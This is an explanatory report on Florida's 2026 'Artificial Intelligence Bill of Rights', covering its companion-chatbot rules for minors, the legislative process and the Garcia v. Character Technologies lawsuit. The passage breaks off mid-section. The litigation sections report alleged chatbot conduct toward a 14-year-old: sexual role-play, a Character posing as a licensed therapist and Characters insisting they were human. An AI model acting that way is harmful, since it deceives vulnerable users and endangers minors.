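# Florida's "AI Bill of Rights": what the bill said, why it failed and what followed

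## Companion chatbots, the Florida Legislature and the law before the bill

The Florida Senate passed the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" twice in 2026, on March 4 as SB 482 and on April 28 as SB 2-D, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it either time, so it did not become law. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican whose party controls both chambers, had pushed for it since December 2025. The bill covered personal data, AI-made likenesses, classroom software and state contracts, among other things, but the longest-running argument over it was about children and companion chatbots.

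### What a companion chatbot is

A companion chatbot is an AI program that people talk to for company. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) on SB 2-D described these programs as generative AI that simulates a human relationship by mimicking human traits, emotions and intentions. Designers generally make them talk like a friend or confidant. The analysis warned that children and teenagers are especially likely to trust the chatbots and grow attached to them.

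People use a search tool to get an answer, or a customer-service bot to find an order or get a refund, and then they leave. They use a companion chatbot for the conversation itself, choosing or writing a personality and returning to it day after day. The Senate's legal definition was based on behaviors such as remembering past sessions and asking unprompted emotional questions. According to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the popular chatbot service Character.AI, said on a podcast in 2023 that the platform's purpose was not to replace Google but to "replace your mom".

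On Character.AI, users chat with "Characters", which can be fictional people, celebrities, or figures that users build by typing a name and a description. The screen looks like an ordinary messaging app. Dots appear while a Character "types", and its replies contain stutters and fillers such as "Uhm". These details come from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit against the company. Some Characters could also present themselves as psychologists or doctors, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

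Companion chatbots are hard to distinguish from general-purpose assistants, because people confide in those too. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide on it each week, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Anyone drafting a law on companion chatbots therefore has to decide whether it covers ChatGPT.

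### The death of Sewell Setzer III and his mother's lawsuit

The bill's supporters in Florida most often cited the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando who died by suicide in February 2024. *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House*, a report by the Miami television station Local 10 from shortly before the first Senate vote, opens with his case. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a federal lawsuit against Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its founders Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders were former Google engineers whom Google had rehired that August as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's technology.

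According to the complaint, Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up, and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that turned romantic and sexual, and also with one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. He spent more time alone, quit the junior varsity basketball team and did worse at school. A real therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In late February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and exchanged messages with his favorite Character, which asked him to come home to her. He died soon afterward.

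Garcia told the senators that the chatbot never said it was not human and never sent her son to a person who could help. She said the platform had no way to alert an adult, and that the company had kept his last messages from her by claiming them as trade secrets. The Florida bill's reminders that a chatbot is not a person, and its account controls for parents, seem to respond to complaints like these.

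No court tested her account at trial. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that a chatbot's words are speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would support a legal claim.

In May 2025 Conway let nearly all of the claims go ahead. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' free speech rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she found its argument weak because it had likened its Characters to video games and social media, which do have First Amendment protection, without explaining how they were alike. Conway cited a 2024 opinion in which US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett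 suggested that an algorithm carrying out its owner's decision to exclude a message is expressive, whereas a platform whose owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool might not be expressing anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case.

She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage". Her ruling left open whether the Constitution protects chatbot output. She declined to end the case on that ground before anyone had gathered evidence, and the company could have raised the argument again.

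The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, called her analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In a brief that Legal Newsline quotes, FIRE argued that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. The comparison seems strongest for Characters that users write themselves. But the complaint alleged that even those draw mainly on the company's programming and training data, so a user's few lines of description may account for little of the output.

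Conway's ruling on product liability may prove just as useful to later plaintiffs. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove carelessness. The company argued that its app was a service, and courts have long refused to treat ideas or words as products. Conway allowed Garcia to use product law for harm caused by the app's design, but not for harm caused by what the Characters said. The design claims covered the app's failure to check ages, its human mannerisms and the lack of any way for users to block indecent content. John O. McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability here because courts cannot weigh all its consequences and may scare companies away from systems that do more good than harm. His objection is weaker against Garcia's negligence claim, which Conway also allowed,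 because negligence requires proof of carelessness. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require physical contact and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia herself.

The case ended before any appeals court could rule on it. On January 7, 2026, six days before Florida's regular legislative session opened, the parties told the court they had settled, and Conway dismissed the suit. They had 90 days to complete the deal or, with good cause, reopen the case. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. In late February an Orlando law firm was still fighting for a share of what Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described as a pending settlement.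 The 90 days ran out in early April, and there has been no report of the case reopening. Legislators therefore had only one trial judge's preliminary ruling to guide them when they debated the bill, and whether chatbot output is protected speech is still unsettled.

Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat before the settlement, a stricter rule than the bill's, which would have let minors hold accounts with a parent's consent. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Several states had been investigating it since Garcia's suit, and two days after the filing a group of state attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. On December 2 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the app's buyer. *Character.ai Announces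 Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million and the deal includes 21 million user accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sale is due in December.

### How a bill passes or dies in Florida

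The Florida Legislature has a 40-member Senate and a 120-member House, and both must pass the same text before a bill goes to the governor. Sponsors usually file a matching bill in each chamber. Legislators call these companion bills, a term unrelated to companion chatbots. Senator Tom Leek filed the AI Bill of Rights in the Senate as SB 482, and Representative Alex Rizo filed its House companion, HB 1395.

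Each chamber then refers its bill to one or more committees, which can amend it, approve it or not schedule it. Both Senate committees assigned SB 482 voted for it, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) of February 20. The second, Appropriations, unanimously approved a rewritten version. HB 1395 went to a House subcommittee on information technology on January 15 and, as Local 10 reported, appeared to stall there.

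The speaker of the House, in 2026 the Miami Republican Daniel Perez, matters most at this point. The speaker refers bills to committees, appoints the committee chairs and has the main say over what reaches the floor. A speaker can stop a bill by leaving it off the agenda, because a regular session lasts only 60 days (the 2026 one was due to end on March 13) and unfinished bills do not carry over to the next.

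When the Florida Senate passes a bill, it sends the text to the House with a formal message, and the bill stays "in messages" until the House takes it up. If the session ends first, the bill dies, and the official record lists it as "died in messages". Supporters who want to try again have to file a new bill, which is why the AI Bill of Rights has two numbers.

They can wait for the next regular session or hope for a special one. Under the state constitution, the governor can call a special session by a proclamation that names its subjects, but cannot make either chamber vote. State law also lets the Senate president and the House speaker call one together, and members can force one if three-fifths of each chamber agree.

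### The laws the bill would have built on

Florida already had statutes on much of what the bill covered, and several of its provisions were extensions of them.

The broadest is the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's general consumer-protection law. A private plaintiff has to show that a deceptive act or unfair practice caused actual damages. Garcia brought a claim under the act against Character.AI, and Conway allowed it because Garcia alleged that Characters insisted they were real people. The attorney general's office, formally the Department of Legal Affairs, can also enforce the act, and legislators often add new duties to it. In 2024 they required websites with a substantial share of sexual material "harmful to minors" to verify visitors' ages, and made each breach an unfair and deceptive practice with a penalty of up to $50,000.

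Section 540.08 of the Florida Statutes forbids the commercial use of a person's name, photograph or other likeness without consent. The person can sue to stop the use and to collect damages, including a fair royalty. News reports are exempt. The section does not mention AI, but "other likeness" arguably already covers computer-made images, so the bill's added words on generative AI may have mainly clarified existing law.

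A 2023 law, section 287.138, bars state and local bodies from signing contracts that would give firms tied to "foreign countries of concern" access to people's personal identifying information. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Bidders for such contracts must swear that they have no such ties. The bill would have added limits specifically for AI products.

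The Florida Digital Bill of Rights, also from 2023, supplied the idea of deidentified data, which nobody can reasonably link to an identifiable person or their device. Its duties on handling such data apply to very few companies. To be covered, a company must have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and also earn at least half of it from online advertising, run a smart-speaker service or operate a large app store. A start-up that sells chatbot subscriptions would meet none of these tests.

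### Preemption

All of these are state laws, and federal law on the same subject can override them. This is called preemption, and it follows from the US Constitution, which ranks valid federal law above state law. Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether, or it can set a national minimum and leave stricter state laws in force, which is known as floor preemption. For example, the federal minimum wage leaves Florida's higher one in force, and employers in the state have to pay it.

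When the Florida Senate took up the bill, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law that could preempt it. President Donald Trump had signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to a summary by Florida Senate staff. Such an order can lead to lawsuits and put federal money at risk, but invalidating a state statute takes a court ruling, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation.

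Preemption could also affect more than new AI statutes. Garcia's claims rested on Florida law, and a federal act worded broadly enough could block suits like hers. She seems to have seen the risk, since her first request to the US senators in 2025 was to protect the states' product-liability and consumer-protection laws.

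## The governor's proposal and its list of rights, December 2025 to February 2026

### What DeSantis asked for

DeSantis called for an "individual bill of rights" on AI on September 5, 2025, three months before anyone filed one. In a speech to the State Freedom Caucus Summit, a gathering of conservative state legislators, he said he welcomed technologies that "enhance the human experience" but not ones that would supplant it (NTD, *DeSantis Announces 'Individual Bill of Rights' to Protect Floridians From AI*, 2025).

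He gave the details on December 4, at a press conference in The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida. The Florida Governor's Press Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) lists nine requests on AI. Parents would be able to read their child's conversations with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), set the hours of use and be alerted to worrying behavior. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with AI, get consent before using someone's likeness and stop selling identifiable personal data. Nobody could offer "licensed" therapy through AI. Insurers could not deny or adjust a claim based on an AI system alone, and state regulators could inspect the AI systems insurers use. State and local agencies would have to stop using the chatbot DeepSeek and all other AI tools made in China.

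A second package dealt with data centers, the computing sites that AI runs on. DeSantis wanted to stop utilities from charging residents more to support the centers, and to let local governments refuse them. He also wanted lawyers to certify whether they had used AI to write a brief, according to the Florida Phoenix's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025).

DeSantis based his case mostly on concern for children and distrust of what people would do with the technology. He hoped AI would help cure cancer but expected "huge temptations to take this in a very bad direction", according to WUSF's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights to address 'obvious dangers'* (2025). At the same event, Megan Garcia said that an adult who behaved as the chatbot had toward her son would be in jail. DeSantis also opposed a federal ban on state AI regulation. The US House had passed a ten-year ban that summer,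 and although the Senate removed it, the idea had come back in November. He called it an overreach that would put every state "in handcuffs".

A week later President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. DeSantis responded on December 15 at a roundtable in Jupiter, in South Florida, where Garcia appeared with Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother who had also filed a lawsuit involving Character.AI. He said the order could not block state laws and left room for child-safety rules anyway. Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025) also reports his response to the concern that regulation would make American companies lose their lead over China. He said China is not even competing to make the kind of AI that harms children. That argument works for companion chatbots but less well for the bill that followed, because its data rules would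 have applied to any business that "implements" AI technology, which could be almost any business.

### Leek's bill and its House twin

Senator Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed SB 482 on December 22. The bill, *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (Florida Senate, 2026), left out much of what the governor wanted, including provisions on therapy, insurance and lawyers' briefs. A separate bill on data centers was still being prepared that day, according to WUSF's *Artificial intelligence Bill of Rights emerges in Florida Senate*.

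The bill narrowed other requests. Its parental controls applied only to companion chatbots, not to large language models in general. It banned contracts with companies tied to China or another foreign country of concern, rather than the use of Chinese AI. The governor had also asked the legislature to reenact its protections against deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people), but the bill addressed this only in a line in its list of rights.

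The therapy ban would have met resistance. *SB 482* (2026), a set of notes for legislators from the Florida Bar's Business Law Section, reports that some members of its task force argued that keeping AI out of psychology or health care would deny patients better diagnostic tools. This is a reasonable objection to a broad ban, but a weaker one to a rule that only stops a chatbot from posing as a licensed therapist, as one of the Characters Sewell Setzer talked to allegedly did.

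Representative Rizo filed HB 1395 on January 9, 2026, with the same text as Leek's SB 482. Six days later the House referred it to four panels, which the Florida Senate's *HB 1395* (2026) lists as the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, the Civil Justice & Claims Subcommittee, the State Affairs Committee and the Commerce Committee. The Senate had sent SB 482 to only two. HB 1395 never left the first panel. In February the Senate rewrote SB 482, while HB 1395 kept the December wording.

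Legislators had other chatbot bills to choose from. Representative Christine Hunschofsky, a Democrat from Parkland, had filed HB 659 earlier in December. Her bill would have required companies to refer users at risk of self-harm to the 988 crisis line and report the number of referrals to the state each year, whereas SB 482 only required them to notify a child's parents. A third bill, Senator Burton's SB 1344, would have required all users, including adults, to verify their age. SB 482 did not explicitly require age checks, and several commentators raised this gap with the Florida Bar's Business Law Section.

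### The twelve rights

The list of rights was to become section 501.9982 of the Florida Statutes. Leek's original version had nine, and the Senate Appropriations Committee added the last three in February. The table paraphrases all twelve from the February version of the Florida Senate's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026) and shows what would have backed each one.

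| Right | What would have backed it |
|---|---|
| (a) To use AI, within the law, to improve their own and other people's lives | Existing freedom |
| (b) To supervise and limit their minor children's use of AI | New duties for companion chatbot platforms and for schools |
| (c) To know whether they are communicating with a human or an AI | New notices, repeated every hour |
| (d) To know whether AI companies collect their personal or biometric data, and to expect companies to protect and deidentify it | New limits on selling and disclosing data, but no duty to tell users about collection |
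| (e) To sue over commercial use of AI-made likenesses without consent | An amended likeness law |
| (f) To have the law's protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking, with or without AI | Existing criminal law |
| (g) To have the law's protection from criminally altered sexual images | Existing criminal law |
| (h) To know whether anyone used AI to make a political advertisement | Nothing new; a 2024 law covers some advertisements |
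| (i) To sue people who use AI to defame them | Existing defamation law |
| (j) To prevent companion chatbots from posing as copyrighted characters without the owner's written consent | Nothing in the bill |
| (k) To prevent companion chatbots from posing as living people without their written consent | Nothing specific; the likeness law might cover some cases |
| (l) To prevent generative AI from using copyrighted characters without the owner's written consent | Nothing in the bill |

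Later sections of the bill imposed duties to support rights (b) to (e), but the duties were mostly narrower than the rights. The duty supporting right (c) came closest, since nearly every operator of a bot would have had to give the notice. Right (b) covered AI of every kind, but its supporting duties covered only companion chatbots and, from February, classroom software, so they would not have helped a parent worried about a stand-alone image generator. The gap was widest for personal data. No section would have required a company to tell users that it was collecting their data, and a company would have had to deidentify the data only before selling or disclosing it, not while keeping it for its own use.

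Florida law already provided rights (a), (f), (g) and (i). Fraud is a crime even if a chatbot writes the email, and a person who publishes a defamatory statement can be liable even if software helped word it. Restating these rights adds no protection, though it might reassure people who doubt that old laws cover new tools. Right (g), for example, overlaps with the state's deepfake law, section 836.13, which already covers sexual images altered by any digital means to show an identifiable person. The Florida Bar's Business Law Section noted that SB 482 also did not make these crimes violations of the state's consumer-protection act, so the attorney general's office would have gained no new way to pursue them.

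The remaining four rights had no working provision in the bill. The governor's office had said in December that the matter of political advertising was "already in law", which is only partly true. According to Florida Senate staff's January analysis of the bill, the 2024 law, section 106.145, requires a disclaimer only if AI-made content appears to show a real person doing something that never happened and was meant to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue. A campaign that used AI to draw a sunset behind its own candidate would not need a disclaimer. Right (h) covered any political advertisement made even partly with AI, but the bill did not extend the disclaimer requirement to all such advertisements.

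The three rights on characters are odder because they belonged to residents but depended on the consent of someone else, either a copyright owner or the living person whom the chatbot imitated. A resident would apparently have had the right to stop a chatbot from playing a film studio's character without the studio's consent, but no section specified whom the resident could sue or what the company had to do. The studio could already sue for infringement under federal copyright law. Right (k) had slightly more legal support, because the amended likeness law might have applied to a company that sells access to an imitation of a celebrity. But that law accepts spoken consent, while (k) required written consent.

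Leek may have had Character.AI's fictional and celebrity Characters in mind when he added them. Florida Senate staff gave no reason for the additions. Their summary of the February changes mentions only additional "rights" for Floridians, with quotation marks around the word.

### The clause against new rights

Subsection (2) of the same section gives some reason to question the name "AI Bill of Rights". It allowed residents to exercise the listed rights "in accordance with existing law" and barred anyone from reading the section as creating "new or independent rights or entitlements".

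If the Senate had deleted the whole list, the rules on parental consent, hourly notices and data sales would not have changed, because none of them refers to the list and each has its own penalties. Even with the list in place, a resident could not have used right (h) to sue a campaign over an unlabeled AI advertisement. On this argument, the list is only a declaration of what the legislature thinks people deserve, and only the other sections have legal effect.

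A bill can give effect to its opening list of rights in later sections. Subsection (2) limited only "this section", so it did not affect the duties in the later ones, which companies would have had to obey or face large penalties. Those duties seem to have supported rights (b), (c) and (e), and about half of (d), but (h), (j), (k) and (l) had no corresponding later section.

The clause also had a practical purpose. The list described residents' rights as "including, but not limited to" the twelve it named, so without subsection (2) someone could have asked a court to recognize a thirteenth. With the clause, the list's main legal use would probably have been to help judges interpret an unclear duty elsewhere in the bill.

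Still, the title is easy to misread. In *Mind the Gap*, a post for the University of Miami Law Review, Martinez writes that SB 482 "would grant" Floridians the right to know whether they are communicating with an AI, and does not discuss subsection (2). People would have received that information, but because the companies that run bots would have had a separate duty to provide it.

A constitutional bill of rights restrains the government and overrides ordinary statutes. SB 482 would have been an ordinary statute, which a later legislature could repeal, and most of it restrained companies. Even the Florida Digital Bill of Rights of 2023 gives consumers more rights they can exercise themselves, including the right to make a covered company hand over, correct or delete their data. SB 482 left enforcement mainly to the attorney general's office and allowed private lawsuits only for minors harmed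 by companion chatbots and for people whose likenesses someone had used. The similarly named "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which President Joe Biden's White House published in October 2022, was a set of five nonbinding principles for automated systems.

### Two committee votes and a rewrite

The Senate's Commerce and Tourism Committee approved the filed text 10–0 on January 21, according to the bill's official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026). Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances AI "bill of rights" after hours of testimony* (2026) covers the testimony, but it is an AI-generated summary of the hearing and misspells Leek's name, so its details may be unreliable.

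In that account, the supporters included conservative and faith-based groups as well as the Florida AFL-CIO, a labor federation. Julie Barrett, the founder of a civic group, objected that identity checks and stored chat histories would amount to a digital ID and leave permanent records of children that could leak. The bill partly addressed her concern by requiring platforms to delete a minor's personal information after closing the account. But parents could ask for copies of all past conversations, so platforms would presumably have had to store them until then.

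A speaker from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the bill's definitions might cover harmless systems such as spam filters. Senators asked whether the bill covered ChatGPT. Senator Smith wanted audits of AI companies and wanted adults, not only minors, to have a right to sue. Leek promised to tighten the definitions.

He filed a complete rewrite of the bill on February 16 and another the following afternoon. The Appropriations Committee adopted the second on February 18. The vote was 18–0, with members of both parties in favor. The Florida Senate's *Committee Vote Record* (2026) shows that Senator Ileana Garcia added her vote after the roll call. The bill had grown from 23 pages to 32.

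Leek partly kept his promise on definitions. The December definition of a companion chatbot covered any system able to meet a user's social needs, for instance by having humanlike features and keeping up a relationship. The February definition replaced this with the list of specific behaviors, such as remembering past sessions. Leek also redefined artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward goals that humans set. The think tank's complaint still applied, because this definition also covers spam filters.

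The notice requirement for bots became more flexible. The December text required a pop-up message at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour, which is impossible on a phone line or a speaker without a screen. The February text allowed any "other prominent notification", let operators inform users by other means where there was no screen, and exempted bots that only a company's own employees use for internal work.

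The rules for schools were new. They would have required schools to notify parents before giving a child access to AI teaching software, and to let parents opt out. Leek also exempted theme-park chatbots that discuss only the park, created the 45-day cure period, and made an exception to the likeness rules for news reports that acknowledge doubts about whether an image is authentic. The definition no longer included government bodies, which the December text had expressly made subject to the likeness rules.

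In the list of rights, "Floridians" became "residents". The bill defined a resident as someone who had lived in the state for more than six of the previous twelve months, so the change technically excluded recent arrivals. Given subsection (2), they would have lost little. Senate staff kept writing "Floridians" in their analysis.

It is unclear how much of this came from the testimony. The only direct link is Leek's promise about definitions. The new text did not include Smith's audits or lawsuits for adults, and in Citizen Portal's summary nobody asks for the school rules or the theme-park exemption. The text also did not adopt the Bar task force's proposals for age verification, a duty for bots to identify themselves when a user asks, or a start date of July 2027 instead of July 2026.

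The school rules soon changed. On February 25, Senator Erin Grall, who had voted for the bill a week earlier, filed an amendment to replace most of them. Leek responded on March 3 with a substitute of his own.

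## The Senate's bill of March 2026 on minors and companion chatbots

The Senate passed SB 482 on March 4, 2026, the day after Leek filed his substitute. Two sections of the approved text, the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), covered minors and companion chatbots. Section 501.9983 defined the terms, and section 501.9984 listed the duties platforms would have to minors, meaning anyone aged 17 or younger.

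Leek said in a Florida Senate press release that day, *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that companion chatbots can lead children or vulnerable adults to believe they are dealing with a human. He expected that parental consent and regular reminders would do much to fix this.

### Which chatbots the bill covered

To count as a companion chatbot, a product had to be an AI system that people could talk to in ordinary language. Its answers had to be adaptive and human-like, which rules out a menu of prewritten replies. It also had to be capable of meeting a user's social needs by doing three things:

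- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged
- asking unprompted "emotion-based" questions that go beyond a direct answer to what the user typed
- keeping up an ongoing dialogue personalized to that user

The bill joined these features with "and", so it covered only systems that had all three. It would not have covered a romantic role-play app that kept no memory between sessions, or a chatbot with a long memory that could not ask users how they felt. A company could therefore have avoided the rules by removing one feature. That might have been a good result if the removed feature was the one that made children attached, but a chatbot without memory can still have a sexual conversation with a 13-year-old, and the bill's rules for minors would not have applied to it.

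The word "capable" widened the definition because a system only had to be able to do these things. The bill set no minimum for how often it did them.

Even a chatbot with all three features was exempt if it fell into one of four groups:

- chatbots used only for customer service, for a business's internal operations, productivity and analysis, or for source information, internal research or technical assistance
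- chatbots in video games and theme parks that talk only about the game or park and do not discuss mental health, self-harm or material harmful to minors
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses
- AI teaching tools, which had separate rules in the part of the bill on schools

The bill would clearly have covered a role-play companion app with memory. Suppose a 15-year-old has talked to the same invented boyfriend for a month. The app has stored her name and her quarrels with her mother, the character asks why she has been quiet, and each session continues from the last. The company might claim the exemption for video games, but it would not apply once the character discussed her mental health or anything else outside the game.

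A shop's support bot would almost certainly have been exempt because people use it only for customer service, even if it keeps a record of past orders or asks a customer returning a wedding dress whether she is all right. One commentator wanted to limit this exemption to service that does not involve a customer's "social, non-financial needs", according to the Florida Bar's Business Law Section. The Senate-passed bill did not include that limit.

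General assistants such as ChatGPT are harder to classify. One with memory can personalize a long-running dialogue, but it is less clear whether it meets the bill's condition about emotional questions. If a student asks for help with an email to a teacher who failed him, for example, the assistant might draft it and then ask how he is coping, which goes beyond a direct answer. Most general assistants can ask such questions, so the bill, read literally, covers them.

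The definition depended on what a system can do, so the literal reading, which would cover assistants, seems stronger. Their makers could reply that "meeting a user's social needs" implies a product built for company, while theirs is built for work. The productivity exemption would not clearly help them, because it covered only chatbots used solely for the listed purposes, and many people confide in their assistants.

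According to the Bar's notes, Senator Burton's SB 1344 instead used a definition that depended on whether a chatbot exists primarily to simulate emotional interaction. General assistants would fall outside that definition more easily, including one that a lonely teenager treats as a confidant.

### How many minors use companion chatbots

Survey results also depend on the definition used. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, such as conversation practice, emotional support or romantic role-play.

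The Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teenagers of the same ages about particular products in September and October 2025. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* reported that 64% used AI chatbots. ChatGPT was used by 59%, and Character.AI, which had not yet closed open-ended chat to minors, by 9%. In early 2026 Pew reported from the same survey that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

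Both surveys were national, so they give only a rough idea of Florida. They suggest that a bill limited to apps like Character.AI would have reached perhaps one teenager in ten, and that also covering general assistants such as ChatGPT would have extended it to most teenagers.

### Parental consent and five controls

The bill would have required platforms to keep minors from holding accounts unless a parent or guardian consented. "Account holder" included people who had never signed up, if the platform identified them by a unique identifier while they used it. A cookie or device number would presumably count, so a company could not have avoided the rule just by letting children chat without logging in.

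The rule applied only if the platform knew or had reason to believe that the user was a Florida resident, which left out recent arrivals. A child whose family moved to Tampa in June would have had no protection under this section until around December.

The bill also declared that a platform that let a minor hold an account had entered into a contract with that minor. The bill did not explain this clause, but it may have been meant to help in court, since a state can more easily defend a rule about children's contracts than one about what children may read or hear.

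After consenting, a parent had to be able to:

- receive copies of all past and present conversations between the child and the chatbot
- limit the child's time with the chatbot each day
- choose the days and hours when the child could use it
- disable the child's interactions with other account holders on the platform
- receive "timely" alerts if the child told the chatbot of a desire or intent to harm themselves or others

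These controls went further than those in the California and New York laws, according to the Bar's notes. But the alert requirement had gaps. The bill did not define "timely", which could mean a minute or a day. It did not require the chatbot itself to act when a child mentioned suicide, for example by giving the number of a crisis line or ending a role-play. And because only a consenting parent had a right to alerts, the chatbot would have alerted nobody if the child had opened the account by claiming to be 18.

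### Closing accounts and deleting data

The bill provided three ways to close a minor's account. The platform had to terminate certain accounts that lacked parental consent, after giving the user 90 days to dispute the decision. It also had to close an account within five business days if the minor asked, or within ten if a consenting parent asked, and the bill gave no reason for the longer deadline.

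The 90 days were generous to platforms because termination took effect only when that period ended, so a child without consent could apparently have kept chatting for three months. The bill did not specify whether a successful dispute required proof of age, such as an identity document, or only another claim to be an adult.

A parent who had never consented had no express right to close an account. A parent who discovered a child's secret account could perhaps have written to the platform to tell it the child's age. The platform would then have known that it had a minor without consent, and leaving the account open could have become a knowing violation. This might have worked, but the bill did not spell it out. In a separated family, the parent who had not signed the consent would have been in the same position.

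The bill required a platform to permanently delete all the personal information it held about an account once the account was closed, unless state or federal law required the platform to keep it. The bill did not define "personal information". A transcript in which a child shared secrets would seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether a company would have had to do anything about an AI model it had already trained on the transcript.

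### Reminders and harmful material

For every minor's account, the bill also required the platform to tell the minor that they were interacting with AI. The platform had to show a clear notice at the start and at least once an hour, reminding the minor to take a break and that the chatbot was not human. The notice had to be on "by default", which suggests that someone could turn it off, but the bill did not specify whether the parent, the child or nobody could do so.

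The platform's remaining duty was to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing or sharing material harmful to minors, and from encouraging minors to do what the material depicts.

This duty was narrower than it sounds, because the bill borrowed its definition of harmful material from the 2024 law on pornographic websites. According to the Florida Senate staff's April analysis, such material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious value for minors. Instructions for suicide would not normally meet that definition, nor would praise for a girl who has stopped eating. The drafters knew that self-harm content was a separate category, since the exemption for games and theme parks listed self-harm and material harmful to minors separately.

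The bill's only specific measure on self-harm was the alert to parents. It did not require platforms to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide, although the case its supporters cited most was a child's suicide. The bill kept other legal remedies available, so a family could still have sued for negligence, as Megan Garcia did.

In the Florida Senate press release, the Senate's president, Ben Albritton, called it immoral for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment. The bill did not really address this either, since a chatbot could have kept giving a teenager such advice as long as it reminded them every hour that it was a computer.

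### How a platform would know who was a minor

All of these duties depended on age, but the bill did not name a method of checking it.

The Senate-passed bill used neither of two existing models for verifying age. The first was in Florida's law on pornographic websites, which also supplied the definition of harmful material. That law lets a site choose between two kinds of check. "Standard" verification is any commercially reasonable method that the site approves. "Anonymous" verification uses an independent American company, which may not keep identifying information after it has confirmed a person's age or use it for anything else. The Bar's task force had suggested the second model, from a US Senate bill called the GUARD Act, which accepted a government ID or any other commercially reasonable method that works reliably.

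The duty to terminate accounts also applied only if the platform itself treated or categorized an account as a minor's "for purposes of targeting content or advertising". HB 3, the social media law that Florida passed in 2024, has a similar clause, but it requires platforms to close accounts held by children under 14, including the ones they categorize that way, so the duty doesn't depend on the categorization.

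This gave companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages. A company that guessed users' ages in order to give teenagers milder content would have had to close the accounts of minors who lacked consent, while a competitor that never tried to find out would have had no such duty. It is also unclear whether a company that identified minors only to turn on a safety filter would have been "targeting content".

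The general ban on accounts without consent did not have this condition, which limits the harm. But the bill punished only knowing or reckless violations. A company might be reckless if it ignores signals such as a user mentioning her seventh-grade teacher, but probably not if she gives a false birth date and says nothing else about her age. The attorney general's office, which could write rules, and then the courts would have decided how much effort the bill required in cases between these two.

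### Free speech and the fight over HB 3

The main constitutional objection is that minors have free speech rights, including a right to receive speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia doubted in his opinion that a state could bar children from hearing speech without their parents' prior consent. A companion chatbot seems close to a video game in this respect if its output is speech, a question the judge in Garcia's case had declined to decide.

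HB 3 is the closest test of how courts might have treated the AI bill. It bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15. It applies only to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one feature the state considers addictive. Orlando Weekly lists these as infinite scrolling, push notifications, counts of likes and shares, autoplay video and livestreaming.

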